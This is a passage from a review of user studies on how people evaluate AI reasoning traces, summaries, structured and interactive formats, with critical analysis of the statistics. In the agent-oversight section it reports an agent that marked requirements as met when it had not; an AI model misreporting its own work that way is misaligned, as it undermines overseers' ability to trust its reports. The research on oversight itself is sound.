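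Participants rated whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The summary (64.0% helpful) and the two-sided explanation (72.4%) fell between the raw trace and the one-sided explanation.

For traces and summaries, helpfulness ratings mostly reflect whether the person believed the answer. People who called a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who called it unhelpful. For summaries, the figures were 77.3% and 25.0%. For two-sided explanations, they were much closer, at 59.7% and 50.9%. Two-sided explanations also showed the clearest link between helpful ratings and accurate judgements. People judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they didn't. For summaries, accuracy hardly differed (57.0% and 58.3%).

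### Solving problems with a model's help

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a different task. They had 559 people in the United States solve ten logical reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem before answering, and could ask as many further questions as they liked. The researchers chose the problems so that the model alone would get five of the ten right.

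One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw the answers with a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace. The researchers had predicted that any kind of trace would improve people's scores, and that full traces would help at least as much as summaries.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
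| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is the sound one, because both groups used GPT-5 and differed only in whether they saw the summary. People who saw summaries scored 0.07 problems lower on average. Given the size of the groups, the true effect probably lies between a loss of 0.4 problems and a gain of 0.2, so this experiment rules out a large benefit on problems of this kind. People who saw summaries also trusted the AI more and found it more interesting to use, even though it was no more accurate.

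The result for full traces is harder to interpret. People who saw them solved 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, a difference far too large to be chance. But GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally well, which made the answers comparable but not the writing or the replies to follow-up questions. GPT-5 may have been more helpful in conversation.

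The full-trace group also saw the model's final answer only if they pressed a button. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button gave people a chance to think for themselves, so if it affected their scores, it should have raised them. That may be right, but anyone who didn't press it had to work out the model's answer from the trace and may have misread it. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading a trace from the effects of the other model and the button. A cleaner experiment would use one open model and show some people its traces and others summaries of those traces.

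The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped. All three groups scored higher than the model's five out of ten, so people must have correctly overruled it at times. The total score doesn't show how often they accepted its wrong answers.

### Confidence and how people used the reasoning

Participants could barely tell when they were right, whichever format they saw. After each problem, they rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence was higher when they were right than when they were wrong by only 6.5 points with answers alone, 4.7 with full traces and 6.2 with summaries.

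They were also overconfident overall. Their average confidence exceeded the share of problems solved by 19 percentage points with answers alone, 22 with summaries and 27 with full traces. The researchers measured both weaknesses together with a Brier score, which treats each confidence rating as a probability and averages its squared difference from the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a person who always said 50% would score 0.25. The groups did worse than that on average, scoring 0.289 with answers alone, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces.

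People who enjoyed using the system more tended to overestimate their scores more, even after the researchers took trust into account. People who said they carefully planned and monitored their own thinking while working with AI also tended to overestimate more, though that link was weak. Neither pattern shows what caused the overestimates, but asking users whether they check the model's work carefully doesn't seem to be a good way to find out.

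Participants' comments suggest why longer reasoning might not lead to closer checking. In the full-trace group, 35% said they used the model mainly as a source of answers, and 21% said they formed their own answer first and then compared it with the model's. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one of them asked the model to "dumb it down". However, the three groups gave almost the same ratings on a standard workload questionnaire, whereas people in Bhambri and colleagues' study found raw R1 traces more tiring than other formats.

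The two experiments produced conflicting results for raw traces. Chance and the two design flaws in the logic study could explain the whole conflict, but the tasks may also matter. An LSAT problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a person who reads a trace instead of thinking gives up a real chance of finding the answer. Most of the exam participants had no real chance of working out the answer themselves, so a trace could only add to what they knew.

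Records of ordinary chatbot use don't settle this question. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. They recorded whether a user's next message accepted the answer, asked for evidence or confirmation (checking), or disputed the answer (challenging). In one collection, reasoning text was associated more with challenging than with checking, and the reverse was true in the other. The collections cover different models and users, and the records don't show whether anyone read the reasoning.

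### Which flaws readers notice

Both experiments measured whether people ended up with the right answer. Two others altered the reasoning itself to see whether readers would notice.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each, with a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and gave the rest one of three flaws: a missing premise or step (an omission), a statement that conflicted with another (a contradiction), or an invented detail (a hallucination). Participants then judged, yes or no, whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

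| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed contradictions and invented details about two thirds of the time, but missed most omissions. A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice, as with the meeting plan that never mentioned step-free access. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, and in ordinary conversation they would often be right. But omissions were the most common flaw GPT-5.2 found when Park and colleagues had it check unedited explanations from six models.

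When people missed a planted flaw, they trusted the model almost as much as people who had read intact reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23). Those who reported the flaw rated their trust at only 1.99. Agreement with the verdict followed the same pattern. Park and colleagues suggest that people look less closely at reasoning when they like its conclusion. People may also have doubted the verdict because they noticed an error, which would be reasonable. Participants never had to say where the error was, so some may have reported one simply because they disagreed with the verdict.

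The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "obvious". Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning sounded hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it sounded confident, but their trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone discourages scrutiny. However, these percentages seem to include the intact examples, because they average 46%, while the rates for the three kinds of flaw average 58%. Participants who saw a confident tone may therefore have raised fewer false alarms as well as missing more real errors.

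Every participant saw reasoning of some kind, so the study can't show whether reasoning is better than none. Moral verdicts also have no agreed right answer to check them against. The results are most useful as a guide to what a careful format would need to make clear, starting with omissions.

A stated level of confidence can affect people more than a mistake in the argument. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model correctly answered no. Its sound explanation placed Miami in Florida, while its flawed one placed Miami in California but still concluded that the answer was no. Some explanations ended with a sentence expressing certainty or uncertainty about the reasoning.

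People accepted 94% of answers with sound explanations and 86% of those with flawed ones. They accepted 96% of answers with a statement that the model was certain and 84% of those with a statement that it was uncertain, although these statements were unrelated to whether the explanation was sound. If the other questions worked like the Miami example, people who rejected an answer because of a flawed explanation were rejecting a correct answer. Their suspicion was reasonable, but we can't tell from the study whether it would have helped them reject wrong answers.

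Sun, Wei and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. It came with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button, much as chatbots hide their summaries behind a menu. The timing made no significant difference, but with only 22 or 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

When the researchers asked what made reasoning useful, participants favoured separate steps they could check one at a time. One wanted to see "at what step the answer is going in the wrong direction". The study didn't test whether separate steps help, but Lim and colleagues compared layouts of this kind by asking people to find errors in them.

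## Do structured text formats help people find errors better than a plain chain of thought?

The most direct comparison so far suggests that structured formats are no better than a plain chain of thought for helping people find errors. In September 2026, Lim and colleagues reported an experiment in which 50 students looked for planted errors in solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats. Students identified the faulty step most often, and raised the fewest false alarms, when they read a plain chain of thought. But the difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance, and the plain chains were short, tidy lists, unlike a raw reasoning trace.

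### Six ways to write out a solution

The six formats come from prompting methods that researchers designed to make models more accurate, not to help readers. Invented examples based on the hall problem (18 rows of 24 seats, one-sixth of the seats reserved for staff, 35 broken) show how the formats differ.

| Format | How GPT-5 produced it | What a reader might see |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | It got the question with no request for reasoning | 325 seats, perhaps with a line of working |
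| Plain chain of thought | It was told to think step by step | 18 × 24 = 432. A sixth is 72, which leaves 360. 360 − 35 = 325. |
| Majority vote | It saw worked examples and solved the problem five times, and the most common answer won | Several chains like the one above |
| Plan then solve | It listed the quantities and made a plan before calculating | Plan: find the total, take off the staff's share, take off the broken seats. Then the calculations. |
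| Ordered subproblems | It split the question into at most six smaller ones and answered them in order | How many seats are there? 432. How many are left after the staff's sixth? 360. And so on. |
| Reusable template | It picked a general method from a library and filled in the details | For problems about part of a whole, find the whole and subtract each part. Here the whole is 432. |

The problems came from three sets. The first was the primary-school arithmetic mentioned earlier. The second, HotPotQA, has questions that require combining facts from several passages. The third, BIG-Bench Hard, supplied problems involving long sums, ambiguous pronouns, dates and the order of five objects.

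Lim and colleagues recruited the students in university classes. Each student saw three problems from one problem set, each in all six formats in random order. The researchers used one problem to test whether the student could find errors, one to ask about the structure of the reasoning, and one to ask about trust. In the error problem, some of the six traces contained a planted mistake and the others were correct.

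Seeing the same problem six times probably made errors easier to notice. A student who had read one correct solution to the hall problem would know the answer was 325 and would suspect any trace ending in 335. The random order prevents this from favouring one format, but an ordinary user gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

### What the students caught

Each format received 50 judgements, one from each student, except for majority vote, where students judged three chains each.

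| Format | Faulty traces flagged | False alarms on correct traces | Faulty step named, if the student named a step | Faulty step named, out of all faulty traces | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 57.7% | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 87.5% | 11 |
| Majority vote | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65.2% | 0 |
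| Plan then solve | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50.0% | 13 |
| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73.1% | 11 |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44.4% | 7 |

Students flagged over 90% of faulty traces in every format, so the formats hardly differed in error detection. Even when students saw only the answer, their detection rate was 84 percentage points higher than their false-alarm rate, the same gap as with the plain chain of thought. Students may have solved the problems themselves or compared the six answers, and neither requires much reasoning text.

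The formats differed more in localization. Lim and colleagues' main percentages leave out students who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". The fifth column counts those students as failures, which fits the definition of localization used here. Plain chains still score highest on this count, but ordered subproblems drop from 90.5% to 73.1%. The low score for the answer alone means little, since a reader can't say much about where an error lies in a text with hardly any steps.

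### How much of this could be chance?

Plain chains had 2 false alarms in 26 judgements (7.7%), and plan then solve had 5 in 26 (19.2%). By Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, a gap at least this large would appear 42% of the time if the format made no difference (p = 0.42). The comparison of plain chains with ordered subproblems is also inconclusive (p = 0.24), and so is the comparison with plans, subproblems and templates combined, which had 14 false alarms in 73 (p = 0.22). An experiment would need about 140 correct traces per format, instead of 26, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 7.7% and 19.2%.

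The localization results are stronger. People located errors better in plain chains than in plan-then-solve traces (p = 0.004 using the published counts). Counting all faulty traces, p is 0.01 for that comparison and 0.003 for plain chains over templates. But the experiment found no clear difference between plain chains and ordered subproblems (p = 0.29), so it doesn't show that structure in general makes errors harder to locate.

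Even the stronger results are less certain than these p-values suggest. Plain chains were singled out because they scored highest of the six formats, and the highest of six scores is more likely to stand out by chance. There were also only 42 faulty traces, about seven per format, so several students judged the same error. One or two confusing errors could have lowered a format's score considerably.

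Plans make this kind of confusion more likely. Suppose a plan for the hall problem lists 42 seats per row instead of 24, and a later step multiplies 18 by 42. The planted error is in the list, but a student could reasonably point to the multiplication. The students' answers about the type of error suggest something like this may have happened. Of the 12 who found the faulty step in a plan-then-solve trace, none identified the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chains and 11 of 19 for subproblems.

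Lim and colleagues also had faulty HotPotQA traces in only some of the formats, so part of the difference between formats may come from the mix of problems.

### Plain chains that were already tidy

The traces averaged fewer than four steps. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it probably worked out the answer in a hidden trace before writing even the plain version. Students therefore read something closer to a short explanation than to the 156-sentence traces described earlier. A four-step list is easy to follow without labels. Headings and subproblems might be more useful in a long text, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

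The formats also differed in wording, length and amount of detail, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, because each used a different prompt. The template library held 21 methods for mathematics problems and none designed for HotPotQA's questions about people and places, so a poor result for templates may reflect a poor choice of template.

### Noticing a change of approach

For the problem about structure, students named the step where the reasoning changed approach, the step that led most directly to the answer, and a step that introduced an important supporting fact. Lim and colleagues conclude that structure helps people see where the reasoning shifts but not which steps matter.

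The differences behind the first half of that conclusion are small. Students named a shift in 64% of template traces, 60% of plan-then-solve traces and 58% of plain chains. The last two differ by one student in 50. The question also had no right answer. The measure counts any student who named a step instead of choosing "None" or "Not sure", and 48% of students named a shift even when they saw only the answer.

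The evidence on important steps is clearer. The researchers measured how much people agreed on which step led most directly to the answer, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.30 for plain chains, 0.26 for plans, 0.19 for ordered subproblems and 0.11 for templates. None of these is high. Readers who disagree about which step matters most will probably check different steps, and some will spend time on one that doesn't matter.

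People agree more when they have fewer steps to choose from. In *GPO* (2025), 50 college students picked the most critical step from four candidates, one chosen by the researchers' method and three at random. Between 44% and 88% picked the method's step, depending on the problem, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A format that marked a few candidate steps might therefore help readers decide where to look, if it marked the right ones.

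### The format students preferred

Students tended to prefer structure, although it did not help them find errors. Of the 50 students, 31 chose plans, subproblems or templates as the most helpful format overall, and only 14 chose one of the other three formats. Plan then solve received 13 votes, but plain chains and ordered subproblems received 11 each, and a two-vote lead is weak evidence of which format people like best.

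The students' judgments were partly right. Sixteen said plain chains made errors easiest to detect, more than chose any other format. Ordered subproblems got the most votes for locating errors, with 13, and came second in the actual localization results. Lim and colleagues emphasise that the format students rated best for catching mistakes also produced the most false alarms, but this claim depends on which survey question is used and rests on five false alarms for subproblems.

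The clearest mismatch was between students' confidence and their ability to find errors. When asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 students chose plans, 15 chose subproblems and 4 chose plain chains. But students named the faulty step only half the time with plans.

Students also rated how far they would rely on each format and whether they would verify it first. Plain chains had the highest average reliance rating, 4.04 out of 5, followed by plans at 3.88. Students were most inclined to verify the answer when they saw no reasoning. The ratings came from a separate problem, apparently without planted errors, so they show how much students trusted the text but not whether they would still have trusted it if it had contained a mistake.

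### The same words with the facts marked

Keeping the words the same gives a cleaner test of layout. *HoT* (2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which a model highlights the key facts in a question and highlights them again where the answer uses them. The researchers took 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without the highlights. They showed 63 students ten answers each, either all with highlights or all without, and gave them up to two minutes per answer.

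| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The 17-point drop in how often they rejected wrong answers is unlikely to be chance. Assuming about 31 students per group, a difference that large would occur in only about 1 in 100 experiments if highlights had no effect.

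The researchers argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On these figures, highlights would improve accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, users would accept more wrong answers. With a model that is right 90% of the time, users checking 1,000 answers would accept about 45 wrong ones with highlights and 28 without.

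This matters for intent-and-constraint steps, which list the source of each input. In the meeting plan, highlights could link the "12" and "$45" in the lunch calculation to the organiser's request. Both numbers are correct, and a reader who saw them matched to their source might not notice that the calculation leaves out the two days.

### Tests of goals and requirements

No published experiment appears to have asked people to find errors in steps that state both an intent and the constraints on the result. Of Lim and colleagues' six formats, ordered subproblems come closest, because readers can see from each question what its answer is for. The template method also had GPT-5 write down an objective and constraints, but only for the problem as a whole and apparently as notes for its own use. None of the formats gave each step conditions that a reader could check.

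*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested the nearest equivalent. Each step had a labelled goal, the premises it used and a partial result. Readers could trace where a number came from by following references between steps, and could click on the references to highlight the connections. The lunch step would have "find the cost of lunch for the whole meeting" as its goal, 12 people and $45 as its premises, and $540 as its result. It would not separately state that the result must cover both days.

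Schröppel had 80 people each check four of a Llama model's solutions to arithmetic word problems, two correct and two wrong. People who saw labelled steps rated them easier to use (6.09 out of 7, compared with 5.69 for a standard chain of thought) and more useful (5.83 compared with 5.43). But they judged 62% of the initial answers correctly, compared with 68% for those who read the standard version, though this difference was not significant.

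Similarly, only 13 of the 37 people with labelled steps correctly recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 people with the standard chain (p = 0.08). The labelled version was about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out its benefit. Another possible explanation is that the errors differed between formats, because the model generated separate solutions for each. Clickable references also don't seem to guarantee better checking, although *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that interactive displays helped people locate errors.

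*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a format closer to constraints, using an AI agent that searches the web to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The interface listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements an answer had to meet, with each requirement marked as met, unknown or contradicted. Users could click on an item to see the relevant part of the agent's record.

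Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers, half with this checklist interface and half with the agent's ordinary record of its actions. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the checklist, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. Their figures imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the checklist.

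Participants who correctly rejected an answer did so faster with the checklist, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the checklist, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the interface showed one even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. An intent-and-constraint step would have the same weakness if the model that wrote the step also marked its constraints as met.

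These experiments tested parts of the proposed format, and a combination could work better than its parts. Still, there is little reason to expect a large improvement from adding labels alone. People liked the goals and checked faster with the requirements, but neither clearly helped them catch more errors.

### Missing conditions

Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and wrong premises, so their results don't cover omissions such as the missing step-free access in the meeting plan. Park and colleagues found that participants were most likely to miss a flaw and still report high reliance on the model when the flaw was an omission. This happened in 27.5% of trials with an omission, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details.

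An interface can ask the reader to look for missing conditions instead of relying on the model to list them all. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an incorrect step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Everyone saw the same plans. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, and another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

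Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Adding the exercise about a changed step did not reduce overreliance further. Participants thought the changed-step exercise was more helpful, so again their preferences did not match what improved their judgement.

The experiment is not a test of structured steps, because the writing tasks were open-ended and the researchers did not compare plans with free-form reasoning. But it does suggest asking people to state the assumptions behind a step. An organiser who had to do this for the room booking might think of the stairs, even if the stairs were missing from the model's list of constraints.

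## Do interactive and graphical displays of the reasoning help?

Interactive and graphical displays let people take the reasoning one step at a time, click on a number to see where it came from, or look at a diagram instead of sentences. In one experiment, students located errors considerably better with displays like these than with static text. For most other tools of this kind, the evidence is mainly users' opinions.

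### One solution, four displays

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, presented at the IUI conference on user interfaces in March 2026, reports a study of 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems. Nine solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type. With no time limit, the students judged whether each solution was right and, if they thought it was wrong, typed in the step with the error.

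The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays. They first had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite every solution with tags marking the parts of the reasoning. A model then combined the tagged solution with a template that set the layout for each display. Because the content came from the same tagged solution, all four groups saw essentially the same reasoning. This makes the comparison fairer than the one by Lim and colleagues, in which GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format.

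One example problem is to find the area of a bathroom 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The answer is 50 square feet.

| Display | What a student might see |
|---|---|
| Static text | The whole solution at once, as ordinary text |
| Step-by-step text | Blocks that appear one at a time, such as "Width = 60 in ÷ 12 = 5 feet", with each quantity in its own colour |
| Pseudo-code | Lines resembling a computer program, run one at a time, next to a panel with the current value of each variable |
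| Graph | Boxes joined by arrows: 60 inches leads to 5 feet, 120 inches leads to 10 feet, and both lead to 50 square feet |

The three interactive displays also kept the problem on the left of the screen and the explanation on the right. They listed the given numbers and the goal in a short summary and used the same colour for a quantity wherever it appeared. Students could play the explanation, pause it and step back through it.

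| Display | Judgements that were correct | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

In the study, all three interactive displays beat static text on both accuracy measures. Accuracy didn't differ reliably among the three, and no two displays differed reliably in time.

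### How well does the result hold up?

The first column is weak evidence, because a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, better than any group did. A display could therefore have raised the score just by making people more suspicious.

Each student saw only one correct solution, so the false-alarm rate for each display has to be estimated from about 31 judgements. The overall scores still limit the range of possible error-detection rates. Students with static text judged an average of 7.35 of their ten solutions correctly. They caught 71% of the nine faulty ones if they all accepted the correct solution, and 82% if none of them did. For the graph, the range is 84% to 95%. Students with the graph therefore caught more errors, whatever the false-alarm rate was in either group.

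That rate would matter a great deal with a more accurate model. If a model were right 90% of the time, and the graph made people reject right answers 1.5 percentage points more often than static text did, the false alarms would cancel out the benefit of the extra errors people caught. The experiment had 31 judgements per display, too few to detect a difference even ten times that large.

Localization is stronger evidence, because a student who rejects every solution still has to identify the faulty step. Localization accuracy was 19 percentage points higher with the graph than with static text. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen student with the graph would do better than one with static text about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. It is unclear whether the localization percentages cover all the faulty solutions or only those that students flagged. If they cover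 only flagged solutions, the graph's advantage across all faulty ones is probably larger, since students with the graph also flagged more of them.

The statistics contain some errors, however. The paper gives the same result for the overall difference between displays in accuracy, in localization and in time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004). Three separate sets of measurements would almost never produce the same number, so someone probably copied it from one to the others. One of the localization results, a test statistic of 300.8, is impossible. The test counts pairs of people, with half a point for a tie, so the statistic must be a whole number or end in .5.

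The accuracy result for step-by-step text is also doubtful. The paper reports p = 0.047 after correcting for multiple comparisons, but recalculating from the published statistic, with about 31 people per group, gives roughly 0.03 before correcting for three comparisons and 0.08 after. The graph's advantage is large enough to hold despite these problems, if the reported percentages are right.

The materials limit how far the result applies. The solutions were short, and most undergraduates can do school arithmetic without help. The researchers compare their participants to programmers who review someone else's code, but a reviewer who can easily write the code is better able to check it than most chatbot users are to check an answer. The high error rate may also have kept students alert. In the experiment on highlighted facts, where half the answers were wrong, colour made students less likely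 to reject the wrong ones.

As in other studies, people's opinions didn't exactly match their results. Students with the graph gave the highest ratings for understanding and for finding errors, which fits how they did. But students most wanted step-by-step text for studying maths, and they found pseudo-code most engaging. Only 57% of students with pseudo-code gave a neutral or positive rating to seeing one step at a time, compared with 82% of those with step-by-step text, although the two groups located errors equally well.

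### What interaction can add to structured steps

The experiment can't show which feature helped, because the graph came with a summary, colours and playback buttons, and the static text had none of them. Static text with a summary beside it might have done nearly as well. Still, interaction could plausibly help in ways that labels on a page cannot.

An interactive display can pace the reader by revealing one step at a time. This makes it harder to jump to the conclusion and then skim the steps that lead to it, as a person can with static text. In the meeting plan, the organiser would have to look at $540 for lunch before learning that the equipment fits the budget. But pacing suits short solutions better than long ones. A trace of 156 sentences would take 156 clicks, and anyone who wanted to compare two distant steps would have to go back and forth.

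When the problem stays on screen, people don't have to remember it. If "two days" is always visible on the left, the organiser might notice that the lunch calculation never uses it. The summary in the maths experiment also stated the goal, so it was the closest thing in that experiment to an intent, although it covered the whole problem instead of one step. A model wrote the summary, so it could leave something out, as a list of constraints can.

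A graph is particularly useful for tracing a value to its source. Suppose a solution to the bathroom problem converts the width from inches to feet but not the length. The graph would show a division by 12 between the width and the area, but none between the length and the area, and a reader could see the difference without doing any arithmetic. In a graph of the meeting plan, arrows would run to the lunch cost from "12 people" and "$45", but not from "2 days". Structured steps contain the same information in their lists of inputs, but the reader has to notice that an item is missing from a list. A graph may make the omission easier to see if the number of days has its own box.

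### A map of a long trace

Diagrams become harder to read as the reasoning grows. After surveying nine experienced users, Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag for traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. It splits a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. To find errors, it checks factual claims by searching the web and translates logical steps into formulas that a solver can test.

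ReasonDiag draws every sentence as a circle on a horizontal line. Circles for errors are red, and red arcs connect an error to later steps that depend on it. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries and shows the premises of any step the user clicks. The full text remains available alongside.

A mathematics student used the interactive display on the 97-step calculation in which the model fails to lower the thousands digit. The student filtered the display to show the answer, which had a red outline, meaning it depended on an earlier error. The student then clicked on the answer and followed the red path that appeared back through the trace to the step with the missing subtraction. Reading from the beginning would have meant working through all the failed repairs too.

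The red marks are often wrong, though. Chen and colleagues compared the error detection on 13 traces with GPT-5, which was given a simple instruction to judge each sentence.

| Measure (average over 13 traces) | ReasonDiag | GPT-5 with a simple instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences that it flagged | 80.1% | 65.8% |
| Flagged sentences that were wrong | 30.6% | 43.2% |

At these rates, in a trace with ten wrong sentences, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, of which 8 would be wrong. GPT-5 would flag about 15, of which 6 or 7 would be wrong. ReasonDiag would therefore catch one or two more real errors, but the user would have about ten more false alarms to check. ReasonDiag did better than GPT-5 at finding errors on only seven of the 13 traces, and did worse on three.

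Chen and colleagues argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, since the user would have to search the whole trace to find it. This is reasonable if the user checks the flags. On a trace with 154 checkable claims, ReasonDiag found every error, but only 5% of its flags were right. It misclassified an early step and flagged many steps that depended on it. The arcs could help here, because a user who finds that the early step is sound can dismiss many of the later flags at once.

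Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two faulty traces after a guided introduction. On average, they rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the answer was correct. The evaluation collected these opinions but did not measure how many errors people found or how long they took. No group read plain text alone, so the evaluation did not test Chen and colleagues' claim that the tool helps "compared to reading plain texts alone".

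One participant complained that with many crossing lines it became impossible to tell which steps were connected. A map can lead people to the right sentence, but they still have to understand why it is wrong. Another participant said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Chen and colleagues observed that people could deal with a false fact at once when they saw the evidence against it, but took longer with subtle logical errors.

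### Reasoning that people can edit

Some displays let people change the reasoning as well as inspect it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Hippo, which uses GPT-4o to sort a DeepSeek R1 trace into a tree of topics. The tree appears one piece at a time, and people can rewrite, delete or add to it. Hippo also stops and prompts the user for information that the reasoning depends on and only they know, such as their budget for a holiday. R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

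Sixteen people used Hippo and a plain-text version of the trace, both of which they could edit. They worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Editable text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
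| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence about the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
| Likely future use | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

People felt more in control and more aware of assumptions with Hippo, but the study did not test whether they could name the assumptions. The dilemmas have no right answer, so the rise in confidence could be good or bad. The rise may also be due to chance, since the researchers compared nine ratings and this one only just reached significance.

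Seven people rated themselves more cautious about the final response after using Hippo, and seven rated themselves less cautious. One person in the less cautious group had spent longer on the reasoning and therefore trusted the response to follow it. That trust would be sensible if the response did follow the edited reasoning, but the study didn't check this either.

Hippo highlights the parts of the reasoning tree that relate to a sentence in the response. GPT-4o chooses these parts by judging whether they support the sentence, so a highlight doesn't show that R1 used that part to write it. Deleting a branch and seeing the matching advice disappear would be somewhat better evidence that R1 used the branch, as in the experiments that delete steps from a trace.

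Hippo's questions seem to have mattered more than its editing tools, because participants rarely changed the tree unless Hippo paused with a question. With the plain text, one participant knew that editing was possible but didn't know where to start. In the meeting example, a question about whether the room has stairs could prompt the organiser to supply the missing fact, but Hippo would include that question only if the subject had come up in the trace.

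Criticality, the evidence tool by Chang and colleagues, prompts the user for agreement earlier. It helps people make decisions from long reports, and begins by showing its interpretation of the goal, which the user can correct before the tool goes on to assumptions, viewpoints, options and consequences. Clicking on a piece of evidence opens the relevant passage in the report. If the report contradicts an assumption or gives it too little support, the tool switches the assumption off, and later steps leave it out unless the user switches it back on.

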